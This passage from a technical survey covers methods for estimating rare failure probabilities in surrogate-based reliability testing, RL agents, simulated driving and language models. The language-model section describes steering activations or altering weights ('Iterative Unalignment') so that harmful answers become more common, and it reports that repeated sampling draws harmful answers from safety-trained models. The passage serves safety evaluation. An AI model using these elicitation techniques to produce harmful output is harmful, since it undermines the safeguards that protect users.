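1. Fit a Gaussian process to all the tests so far and compute the predicted failure chance π at each pilot input.
2. Place a small bell curve on every pilot input and weight it by π^0.97. The sum of these curves is a smooth proposal that is highest where inputs are both likely and predicted to fail.
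3. Mix in a share η of the input distribution p, as in a defensive mixture. The share shrinks slowly from round to round.
4. Draw five inputs from the mixture and run the system on them.

The importance weight of each test is p divided by the average of all the proposals used so far, so tests from early rounds still count. The final estimate combines a large importance sample from the surrogate with a correction from the real tests.

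The proposal provably converges to the ideal q* in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The theorem requires the share η to tend to zero, but slowly enough that the method would draw infinitely many inputs from p if it ran forever. It also requires the surrogate's error, averaged over p, to tend to zero. When failures are rare, a small average error does not show that the surrogate can find them, because a surrogate that predicts no failures has an average error of only P. The convergence result is therefore informative only when the average error is far below P.

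The paper claims that continuing to draw some inputs from p prevents the method from missing any failure region, but this holds only in the limit of infinitely many draws. In the experiments, the share of inputs drawn from p in round n was 0.3 n^{−γ}, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, about 28 of the first 500 inputs come from p. If none of those 28 produces a failure, the rule of three rules out, at 95% confidence, only missed regions with a probability above about 10% under p.

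The experimental results are good, but the problems had only two to five input variables, and none of the systems tested was a neural network. For a function of two variables with four failure regions, the five starting tests missed three regions, and the search had found all four after 45 tests. For a steel shaft under bending and twisting, with five input variables, the estimate was close to the true failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ after fewer than 100 tests. Plain sampling would need about 21 million tests for a 10% error. The paper acknowledges that both Gaussian processes and sums of bell curves scale poorly to more input variables. Rarer failures would also be a problem, because at a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ the ten million pilot inputs would probably contain no failures.

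### A hundred input variables

*Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network. The network's first layers compress 100 input variables into 10 numbers, and the remaining layers predict g from those numbers. The surrogate only has to be accurate where the current proposal puts its samples, so the method improves the surrogate and the proposal together.

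The method starts with 512 tests drawn from p. Each round then draws 10,000 candidates from the current proposal and chooses 70 of them to test, one at a time. An ordinary neural network gives no σ, so neither U nor expected feasibility is available. The score for each candidate is instead

$$-\,|\hat g(x)| + 0.5\, d(x)$$

where ĝ is the surrogate's prediction and d is the distance to the nearest input already tested or chosen, measured in the 10 compressed numbers. Both terms are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score favours candidates near the predicted boundary but away from one another. After retraining the surrogate, the method updates the proposal by the smoothed version of the cross-entropy method, using predictions in place of real tests.

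One trial problem is a diffusion equation whose coefficient varies randomly along a line. Its failure probability, estimated from ten million plain samples, was 1.39 × 10⁻⁴.

| Method | Tests of the real model | Estimate of P |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy without a surrogate | 4,100 | 1.43 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Surrogate, greedy choice of tests | 220 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Surrogate, random choice of tests | 220 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
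| AK-MCS | 220 | 0 |

The figure of 220 includes only one-fiftieth of the first 512 tests, because 50 repetitions of the experiment shared them. A tester who runs the method once would need about 720 tests, so the reduction compared with cross-entropy without a surrogate is nearly six-fold rather than 19-fold. The reported variation between repetitions, 3.5%, also leaves out any variation from the first 512 tests, because every repetition started with the same surrogate. The comparison with random choice is more convincing, because both versions used the same surrogate design and a similar number of tests. On two heat problems, also with 100 variables, random choice gave estimates 43% and 63% too low, while the greedy choice was within about 1% on average.

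AK-MCS returned zero for much the same reason as in the small-pool example. At this failure probability, 220 random inputs have about a 3% chance of including a failure. The fitted surrogate predicted that every candidate was safe, with U of at least 2, so the search stopped after its first design.

The diffusion problem is easier than its 100 variables suggest. Failure depends on the solution at one end of the line, which has the exact formula

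$$y(1) = \int_0^1 \frac{1-t}{a(t)}\,dt$$

where a is the random coefficient. Since a varies by only about 10%, y(1) is almost a linear function of the inputs. The failure boundary is therefore nearly flat, and the first-order method would probably work well too. Gao and Karniadakis tested only mathematical and engineering models, and the only neural network in their experiments was the surrogate. A classifier's boundary in pixel space may bend in hundreds of directions, which would be much harder to learn from 720 tests.

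### Pixels and scene parameters

Gaussian processes predict g at a new input from tests at similar inputs, but no two patterns of random pixel noise are similar. Two independent patterns of standard normal noise on 784 pixels lie about 39.6 apart, give or take 1, so every tested pattern is about equally far from a new one.

Changing the length scale cannot solve this problem. With ℓ = 10, the kernel above gives any two patterns a correlation of 0.0004, and a thousand tests would reduce the variance at a new pattern by only about 0.01%. With ℓ = 100, the correlation is 0.92 for every pair. The surrogate can then represent little more than a gentle slope, and even a slope has 784 components to estimate. Adding tests also soon becomes impractical, because the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. For 100,000 tests, the matrix K alone would take 80 gigabytes.

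Searching over a few scene parameters avoids the problem, but the estimate then covers only failures that those parameters can produce. The runway study varied only the glide slope and distance in its simulated scene. It lists roll angle, time of day, weather and different airports as possible additions. If 2% of landings took place in fog and the detector missed the runway in 30% of those, fog would add 0.6 percentage points to the failure probability, about as much as the whole estimate of 0.58%.

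Each additional parameter makes the search harder. A grid with 500 points per parameter has 250,000 points for two parameters but about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for six, so the tester would have to sample from the surrogate instead of evaluating it at every grid point. The number of real tests needed to find the boundary also tends to rise quickly, unless the performance function depends mainly on a few of the parameters.

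A tester can also leave some conditions out of the search and let them vary at random in each test. The same input may then pass once and fail the next time, so the surrogate has to estimate the probability of failure at each input instead of a boundary. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* tried this on a simulated agent that moves along a line and receives noisy readings of its position, searching only over the starting point. About 9% of the chosen tests failed, compared with 0.041% of random ones. For the runway detector, weather and lighting would have to vary in realistic proportions, and the simulator would have to render them accurately.

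## Failure predictors for agents and driving systems

A driving policy or robot controller acts many times in a row, and each action changes the network's next input. The tester therefore judges a whole *episode*, which is one run from a starting condition to a crash, a fall or a safe end. Two episodes with the same start can end differently because the simulator, and often the agent, behaves partly at random, so the surrogate again has to predict a chance of failure. A well-trained agent fails so rarely that there are almost no failures to fit the surrogate to. The main solution is to learn where failures occur from weaker, earlier or related agents, and use this to choose starting conditions for the agent under test.

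### What makes episodes hard to test

In a simulator, the tester can change the disturbances at every step, for instance the manoeuvres of nearby cars. The importance weight of an episode is then a product with one factor per step:

$$W = \prod_{t} \frac{p(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)}$$

where s_t is the traffic situation at step t and u_t is what the other cars do next. Long episodes therefore cause the same collapse of the weights as images with many pixels. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre is very rare in ordinary traffic, and the proposal raises its chance to 1% at every tenth of a second. Over 13 seconds, the mean squared weight is a harmless 3.7. Over a 25-kilometre trip at 30 metres per second, it is about 10³⁶.

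If the tester changes only the starting condition, the weight has a single factor, but the tester no longer controls the outcome. Failures are still rare in either case. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* could check its results on a simulated cruise control by plain sampling because about one start in 118 led to a collision. Well-trained agents fail far less often. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a baseline failure rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the four-legged robot Go2, so collecting 100 failures would take about 280,000 episodes. At that rate, 50 trials on a physical robot would have a 98% chance of showing no failures.

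### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied an even rarer failure in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, their simulated humanoid typically fell in one episode out of 110,000, but it had fallen much more often earlier in training. They recorded the start and outcome of each training episode and fitted a network f(x) to predict the chance of failure from the start x. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random exploration, which helps it separate the difficulty of a start from the weakness of the agent.

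To see why this can work, suppose the true chance of failure is a product g(x)h(θ), where g measures how hard the start x is and h measures how weak the agent θ is. (In this section, g is not the performance function.) An agent that fails 1,000 times as often then supplies examples for learning g 1,000 times as fast. Even a large error in h does no harm, because it multiplies every prediction for a given agent by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the starts unchanged.

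To search for a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew a large batch of starts from the input distribution p, ran the agent only on the start with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure probability P, they used importance sampling with the proposal

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The square root is there because the outcome from a given start is random. If f is correct, the mean square of one weighted result is ∫ p²f/q dx, and this choice of q minimizes it. If every start has some chance of failing, sampling in proportion to f instead of its square root gives exactly the same variance as plain sampling, because the few failures from easy starts then have very large weights.

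For example, suppose 1% of starts are hard and fail 1% of the time, while the rest fail once in a million episodes. The square-root proposal runs half of its tests from hard starts, which reduces the relative variance from about 9,900 to 387. This cuts the number of episodes needed by a factor of 26, but estimating P with a 10% error still takes about 38,700 episodes. When the outcome from a given start is random, even the best proposal over starts cannot give P in a single test.

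To sample, the tester draws a start x from p, keeps it with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only on the kept starts. Each kept start has importance weight c/√f(x), where c is the average of √f over many starts drawn from p. Computing c doesn't require running the agent.

### Savings on two simulated tasks

In the driving task, each start was a track described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the humanoid task, each start was a standing pose, and a fall counted as a failure. The search figures below are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to estimate P to within a factor of three in 95% of runs.

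| Task and method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate P, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate P, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor saved far more episodes in the search than in the estimation, which needs samples from every kind of failure. The humanoid search needed about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing but was only 61 times as fast, including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

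Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against plain sampling with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, a stronger reference than most studies of rare failures have. They conclude that the predictor samples from all possible failures, because the variance would otherwise be extremely large. The test is too coarse to show this, because an estimate that missed a region with half of the failure probability would still be within a factor of three of the true value.

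They did not compare their method with the cross-entropy method or subset simulation because, they said, their failure signal is binary. But the lowest height of the humanoid's head during an episode is a natural graded score. The experiments show a large gain over random testing, but they don't show how the older methods would have performed.

The predictor also helped to choose between versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions saved during training, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the tester could pick a version more than three times as reliable as one chosen by random testing.

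### When the new agent fails somewhere else

The approach assumes that the tested agent fails in ways related to how earlier agents failed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones.

One of their comparisons tests part of the assumption by running each finished agent on the exact starts where it had failed during training. On the humanoid, this typically found a failure in about 10,000 episodes, which was better than random testing but some 300 times slower than the predictor. One humanoid agent succeeded from all of its old failure starts but still failed from others. The predictor found failures in all five agents within 56 episodes on average, so similar kinds of starts still caused failures even when the agent could handle the original ones. The driving task provides little evidence on this, because the agents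 had trained on tracks with sharper turns, and fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that could occur in the test.

Training can also make an agent worse. The failure rate of the 50 humanoid versions rose and fell during training instead of declining steadily. Some of this variation is noise, since the best versions failed at most twice in the 160,000 episodes that each version ran.

A new kind of failure can make the estimate less reliable. In the earlier example, suppose further training fixes the hard starts completely but creates a new weakness in another 1% of starts, which now fail 1% of the time. The predictor still ranks these as easy. The failure probability is about the same as before, but half of the tests use starts that are now safe, and only 0.5% use starts with the new weakness. With 10,000 tests, the chance of finding no failure is then 60%, compared with 37% for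 random testing.

If the old failures remain alongside the new ones, the error is harder to notice. The tester sees about 50 failures of the old kind, but in 60% of runs sees none of the new kind. In those runs, the estimate is half the true value, with an apparent error of 14%.

The search does worse than the estimate. With 1,000 candidates per test, nearly every batch contains a start of the kind that used to be hard, and the tester runs that start. The search would reach the new weak spot at most about once in 23,000 tests, so a long run of passes would show only that training had repaired the old failures. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the estimator and using the random result whenever it contains several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests, but it helps only with failures that random testing can find.

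### Updating the predictor during testing

Another remedy is to correct the predictor with results from the agent under test. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start with a network trained on the failures of a surrogate agent, which is a different version of the tested agent or one trained by a different algorithm. Each test then follows the same procedure:

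1. With probability ε, draw a start from p and use it.
2. Otherwise, keep drawing from p until the predictor gives a start a score above a threshold, usually 0.5.
3. Run the agent and record whether it failed.
4. After every 5,000 tests, train the predictor for two more passes on all the results so far.

They tested this on three simulated tasks, none of which involves driving. In PredatorPrey, three agents chase a fourth. In CoopNavi, three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged figure crosses rough ground. They used 200,000 labelled test cases to measure *precision*, the share of flagged starts that fail, and *recall*, the share of all failures that the predictor flags.

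The values before any updating show how well failures transfer between agents. At the threshold of 0.5, the predictor flagged 56% of the tested agent's failures in PredatorPrey, 37% in CoopNavi and 41% in BipedalWalker. Low recall does not by itself prove poor transfer, because some failures are hard to predict even with data from the tested agent. A fairer comparison uses *average precision*, which combines precision at all levels of recall into one score between 0 and 1. In BipedalWalker, the predictor from another agent scored 0.18, close to the 0.21 scored by one trained on the tested agent. In CoopNavi, the scores were 0.12 and 0.67, so most of the useful information did not transfer, even though the surrogate was only a different version of the tested agent.

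The next table gives precision and recall before and after 150,000 tests, with and without a random share.

| Task | Random share ε | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredatorPrey | 0 | 6% → 35% | 56% → 10% |
| PredatorPrey | 0.2 | 6% → 25% | 56% → 24% |
| CoopNavi | 0 | 14% → 77% | 37% → 40% |
| CoopNavi | 0.2 | 14% → 64% | 37% → 51% |
| BipedalWalker | 0 | 17% → 30% | 41% → 4% |
| BipedalWalker | 0.2 | 17% → 35% | 41% → 27% |

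Updating the predictor made the tests more productive in every case, but in two of the three tasks the updated predictor flagged a smaller share of the failures. Without random draws, it trains only on starts it selected, so it learns to recognize a narrower range of failures. Estimating P requires recall more than precision, because rarely sampled failures make importance weights unstable. Lowering the threshold is one way to keep recall high. At a threshold of 0.1, the original PredatorPrey predictor flagged 90% of failures, but only 3% of the starts it flagged failed.

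For when fewer tests can be run, Yang, Xu and colleagues keep three ready-made predictors fixed and learn only how to weight them, which leaves far fewer parameters to fit. They also use importance weights to correct for the uneven choice of training cases. After 10,000 tests, the average precision in CoopNavi was 0.54, compared with 0.21 for the method that retrains a single predictor. But one of the three predictors had been trained on the tested agent. The experiment therefore shows that the method can pick out a good predictor from a set that contains one, but a tester with a new agent usually doesn't have such a predictor.

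### Rare crashes in simulated traffic

In driving, other road users cause much of the danger, so the tester needs a model of how they behave. In the motorway study by O'Kelly and colleagues, the cross-entropy search varied 404 parameters of the network that drove the five other vehicles. Under the resulting proposal distribution, these vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. There were also many sideswipes, partly because the safety score measured time to collision from the centre of the car, and side impacts get lower values on that measure than front or rear ones.

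The paper's tables suggest a more modest gain than the 2- to 20-fold increase in dangerous events. For a driving policy without a camera, the search took 500,000 simulations and the final estimate another 100,000. Using all 600,000 for plain sampling would have given a smaller standard error at each of the four danger thresholds. The search is worthwhile if engineers want the dangerous scenarios themselves or can reuse the proposal distribution. For the policy with a camera, all four estimates were below those from plain sampling, in one case by 2.5 standard errors. The four estimates share the same simulations, so this is only weak evidence that the proposal undersampled some failures.

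*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reduced the testing needed by much more, by interfering with traffic only at critical moments. A formula estimates whether the situation could lead to a crash within about a second. If it could not, all vehicles behave as usual, and the weight for that step is exactly 1. If it could, a trained network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes an adversarial manoeuvre. On 25-kilometre trips, only 0.24% of the steps were critical, or about 20 per trip. In the earlier example, restricting the 1% manoeuvre to that many steps would reduce the mean squared weight from 10³⁶ to 1.2.

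During training, this network receives a penalty for each crash equal to the product of two importance weights, and the average penalty measures the variance of the final estimate. If the network generates its own training data, it can reduce the penalty by no longer producing the crashes that are hardest to evaluate. In the experiment, a network trained this way caused more and more crashes during training, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the training data with a fixed policy that makes an adversarial manoeuvre 1% of the time.

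The next table gives the number of tests needed for a 30% margin of error. It does not include the computation used to train the traffic.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 × 10⁶ | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
| Real car, motorway track | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 156 | 160,000-fold |
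| Real car, urban track | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 117 | 180,000-fold |

The first row has the best support. The team also ran 234 million episodes in ordinary traffic and got the same crash rate, about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per episode. Those episodes included only about 37 crashes, which is enough to confirm the overall rate but too few to tell much about the rarer types of crash. The same trained traffic also worked on a second simulated car without retraining, and testing was again about 1,000 times as fast as in ordinary traffic. This is good evidence of transfer between agents, though both cars had to avoid the same kind of dangerous manoeuvre.

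A car can also fail when the traffic around it is harmless, for instance by steering off an empty road. The method does not make such failures more frequent in testing. If one occurred with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per episode on the two-lane motorway, it would raise the true crash rate by more than 60%, but 91,000 tests would have only about a 1% chance of including it.

The track results depend on further simplifications. A real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles, which followed a simpler traffic model because the full one would still have required around 10,000 laps. The car received the positions of these vehicles by radio, so the estimate does not include crashes caused by a camera or other sensor failing to detect another vehicle. No one could check the estimate directly, because that would have taken 25 million ordinary laps.

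All these crash rates also depend on how well the traffic model matches real drivers. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their recordings of human traffic do not show how people respond to a self-driving car. They argue that the search can still find dangerous scenarios if the model is somewhat wrong, but the estimated probability of those scenarios is only as accurate as the model.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two learned search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to choose disturbances that lead to a failure, and diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model to generate such disturbances. Both found failures in simulation where random testing found none. The failures shared a simple pattern of sensor noise, which engineers can use to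 reproduce the same fault in other driving scenarios. Because random testing found no failures, it provides no reference value for checking a failure rate.

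## Rare failures of language models

A language model can fail rarely for two reasons. It may receive an unusual input, or it may by chance write an unusual answer to an ordinary one. Most chatbots compute a probability for every possible next token and draw one at random, so the same question can get thousands of different answers. If Q(x) is the chance that the answer to input x is a failure, the failure probability is

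$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,Q(x)$$

Two language models can each fail once in a million uses but call for different kinds of search. The first always fails on one prompt in a million and never on any other, so a search over prompts suits it. Anyone who finds the bad prompt can reproduce the failure at will, and a developer can repair it. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every prompt. Because it has no bad prompt to find, someone has to query it about a million times to see it fail, and a search over answers suits it better.

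### Rare inputs to a deterministic model

If the model always outputs the token with the highest score, Q(x) is either 0 or 1, and the problem has the same form as for an image classifier. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how likely a random input is to make a model output one particular target token t. If z_i(x) is the model's score for token i, the performance function is

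$$g(x) = \max_{i \ne t} z_i(x) - z_t(x)$$

which falls to zero when the target draws level with its strongest rival. The target tokens are harmless, and serve as stand-ins for failures because anyone can check whether they appeared.

The models were small transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton wrote eight input distributions, each producing strings of 21 to 34 tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, English words, or Python code ending in a colon. They drew each token independently, so p(x) is a product of known probabilities and the importance weights are easy to compute. Real prompts have no such formula, but a tester could generate prompts with a second language model and use its probabilities as p.

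"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each model and input distribution to measure how often each token came out. It then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for each combination. For hexadecimal strings, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so it used all of them. Each estimation method could make roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. That many random inputs would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of producing a token whose probability is 10⁻⁹.

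### Two ways to search for the inputs

The first method, *independent token gradient importance sampling*, keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities at each position i:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right)$$

Here s_i(v) estimates how much the target's score rises when token v stands at position i, and the temperature T controls how far q moves away from p. The gradient of the target's score gives a linear approximation of this effect for every token in the vocabulary at once. The method works as follows:

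1. Set all the s_i to zero, so that q equals p.
2. Draw 256 inputs from the current q and average the gradients of the target's score over them.
3. Use the same 256 inputs to compute an importance sampling estimate of P.
4. Blend the new gradients with those from earlier batches, giving recent batches more influence, and update q.
5. After 256 batches, report the average of all the estimates.

The method has trouble when tokens matter only in combination. Suppose the model outputs the target only if the last two tokens of the input are the same. If all tokens are equally common, none of them helps more than another on average, so q stays close to p and the search makes no progress.

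*Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* drops the independence and uses the target's score on the whole input:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{z_t(x)}{T}\right)$$

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the long-run frequencies match q. It discards the early part of the walk and weights the rest. The weights require the constant that makes q add up to one, which the method estimates from the walk itself through the identity

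$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{z_t(x)/T}\right] = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{-z_t(x)/T}\right]}$$

Wu and Hilton took the idea for the proposed replacements from an existing algorithm for attacking language models. They point out that any search for failing inputs can become an importance sampler in this way if the tester can compute the ratio p/q.

### Estimating without a failing example

If a search finds no input that produces the target, its estimate of the probability is zero. Wu and Hilton also tried two methods that don't require finding such an input, an approach they call *activation extrapolation*. Both methods run the model on random inputs, fit a distribution to the numbers it computes internally, and use the tail of that distribution to estimate the probability of failure.

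The simpler version, *Gaussian logit difference*, records g on random inputs and treats it as normally distributed. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, takes the 512 activations from which the model computes its token scores. It rescales them to be uncorrelated with variance 1, and then splits each vector into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. If a and b were independent, any a could occur with any b, so the method pairs every a with every b:

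$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ produces token } t\big\}$$

With n = 65,536 this gives 4.3 billion artificial activation vectors, as many as Wu and Hilton used for the reference probabilities. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the computer can count how many of the sorted a values fall inside it instead of checking every vector.

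To see why pairing helps, let a and b be independent standard normal numbers, and let the model output the target when a + b > 5.66. This again has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about one run in 31,600. It is most likely to happen with both numbers near 2.83. Each exceeds that value about once in 430 runs, so a thousand runs will usually contain a high a and a high b, though seldom in the same run, and pairing combines them. When the two parts contribute equally, pairing reduces the number of runs needed from about 1/P to about 1/√P, but it doesn't help if the target depends on a alone.

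The choice of direction therefore matters. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest rescaled activation vector that produces the target. This vector is the design point in activation space. It is much easier to find than the design point in input space, because the model outputs the target exactly when the target's logit exceeds that of every other token, and each of these conditions defines a half-space of activations.

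Uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. If high values of a and b never occur together on real inputs, the method will still pair them and count failures that no input can cause. Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, and its accuracy improved, then levelled off below the accuracy of the two searches. The remaining error must come mainly from the independence assumption, since more samples did not remove it.

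Their case for continuing with such methods rests on an example where searching is hopeless. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a model computes SHA-256 and fails only when it produces one particular output. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output. Changing one character of the input changes about half of the output bits, so near misses don't help, and gradients, splitting thresholds and surrogates couldn't guide a search. But the probability of failure is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

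That estimate assumes the model has no structure that favours the failure. If someone had programmed the model to give the bad output on one prompt in a million, the estimate would be too low by 71 orders of magnitude, while a few million random tests would probably expose the problem. *Estimating the Expected Output of Wide Random MLPs More Efficiently than Sampling* (2026), by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues, later developed the approach for wide networks with random weights. According to Parulekar and Liu, it can outperform random sampling on these networks, including on rare events. Untrained networks are a favourable case because unexpected structure would come from training.

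Extrapolation might also help to repair a model. A developer can train the model to lower its estimated failure probability. If the estimate comes from a search method, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which the developer finds failing inputs and trains on them. Extrapolation could let the developer also train against failures that nobody has found. But the training might lower the estimate only by exploiting its errors, so the developer would need a separate check that failures had become rarer.

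### How the four methods compared

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the loss

$$\frac{P}{\hat P} - \ln\frac{P}{\hat P} - 1$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The next table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions. Its first row shows the best that a tester could do by reporting the same number for every token, which is roughly what random sampling allows with so few calls.

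| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent token gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The independent-token search was best on the smallest model, the two searches performed almost equally well on the middle one, and the random walk was clearly best on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less like linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens. Even the random walk was not very accurate. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to every estimate being 3.8 times too low, or every estimate being 11 times too high.

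The averages also hide large differences between input distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that repeat a simple pattern, compared with 2.30 for the independent-token search. For Spanish text, the independent-token search had the lower loss, at 1.66 compared with 2.19. A tester with a new input distribution would not know in advance which method would do better.

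The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's outputs through a fitted curve that turns zeros into small positive numbers. They fitted the curve using the true probabilities of the other target tokens, which a tester normally doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this step, using a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The two searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

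When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method, which applies splitting to activations, did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, quadratic logit decomposition beat their method because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Someone deciding whether to release a model may well prefer overestimates.

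None of these estimators is reliable for a single token. Parulekar and Liu report that the spread of errors from token to token ranged from a factor of 4 to a factor of more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude). A small part of the apparent error comes from the reference probabilities, since a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives the reference a relative error of 48%. Their splitting method can also reach activations that no text produces, and nobody has tested it on models with more than four layers.

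The searches take much more computation than the table suggests. They need a new run for each target token, so 256 tokens require about 17 million model calls, and they also need gradients. The two extrapolation methods reuse the same 65,536 calls for every token. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Amanda Cao and colleagues, *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in Language Models*, as reducing the computation in this setting.

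Failures that matter in practice are also harder to define than the output of a single token. Wu and Hilton note that a developer worried about a particular token could just filter it out. The failures people worry about usually develop over a long answer or a series of actions.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Now fix the prompt x and let the answer vary. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and anyone who can run the model's weights can compute it exactly. The tester therefore knows the input distribution for this problem, which is the model's own distribution over answers. The proposal q is a second language model that fails more often, and the importance weight of an answer y with L tokens is

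$$w(y) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{p(y_\ell \mid x,\, y_{<\ell})}{q(y_\ell \mid x,\, y_{<\ell})}$$

where y_{<ℓ} is the text before token ℓ. The factors multiply because each token's probability depends on everything written before it, and the whole answer occurs only if the model draws every one of its tokens.

Small differences between the two models therefore build up over a long text, as they did over the pixels of an image. Suppose every token is a choice between two equally likely words, and the proposal shifts the odds to 55:45. The mean squared weight is then 1.01 for one token, 1.65 for an answer of 50 tokens, about 150 for 500 tokens, and over 500 million for 2,000 tokens (a few pages of text).

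A team from New York University and Columbia University applied importance sampling to harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that testing each request once misses most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and used an automated judge to identify harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the team drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

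The proposal distribution comes from a copy of the model whose internal activations are shifted to make harmful answers more common. To limit the importance weights, the method mixes in the original model at every token and switches to it entirely after the first few tokens. The switch matters more for long answers. If the original model has a share of one half at each token, no factor in the weight can exceed 2, but the product over 100 tokens can still reach about 10³⁰. If the switch comes after ten tokens, every later factor is exactly 1 and the weight cannot exceed 1,024. A version of the cross-entropy method chooses the size of the shift, the mixing share and when to switch, using a tenth of the requests.

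Switching to the altered model early in an answer could reduce coverage, because some answers may begin as a refusal and become harmful only later. If the altered model rarely begins with a refusal, such answers will be even rarer in its samples than in the original model's, and the estimate will usually leave them out.

The estimates from 1,000 answers per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The team puts the saving at 10 to 20 times, giving the example of estimating a harm rate near 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. At that rate, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the plain-sampling estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The comparison also excludes requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. The method gives estimates as low as 10⁻¹² for some requests, but there is nothing to compare these with.

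The automated judge's errors also limit the estimate's accuracy, because the estimator measures how often the judge labels an answer harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, the estimated harm rate will be at least about 10⁻⁴ even for a perfectly safe model, however many answers the team samples. A judge that misses some kinds of harm lowers the estimate.

### Changing the weights to build the proposal

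The activation shift has to start from examples of harmful text, and choosing its settings requires some failures to learn from. These may be unavailable when failures are very rare. *Iterative Unalignment*, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs no examples of the failure. Its proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights, and it finds the alteration by training. At each step, the method draws a batch of B texts from the current copy and adjusts the weights to increase

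$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[S(y_i) - \lambda R(y_i)\big]$$

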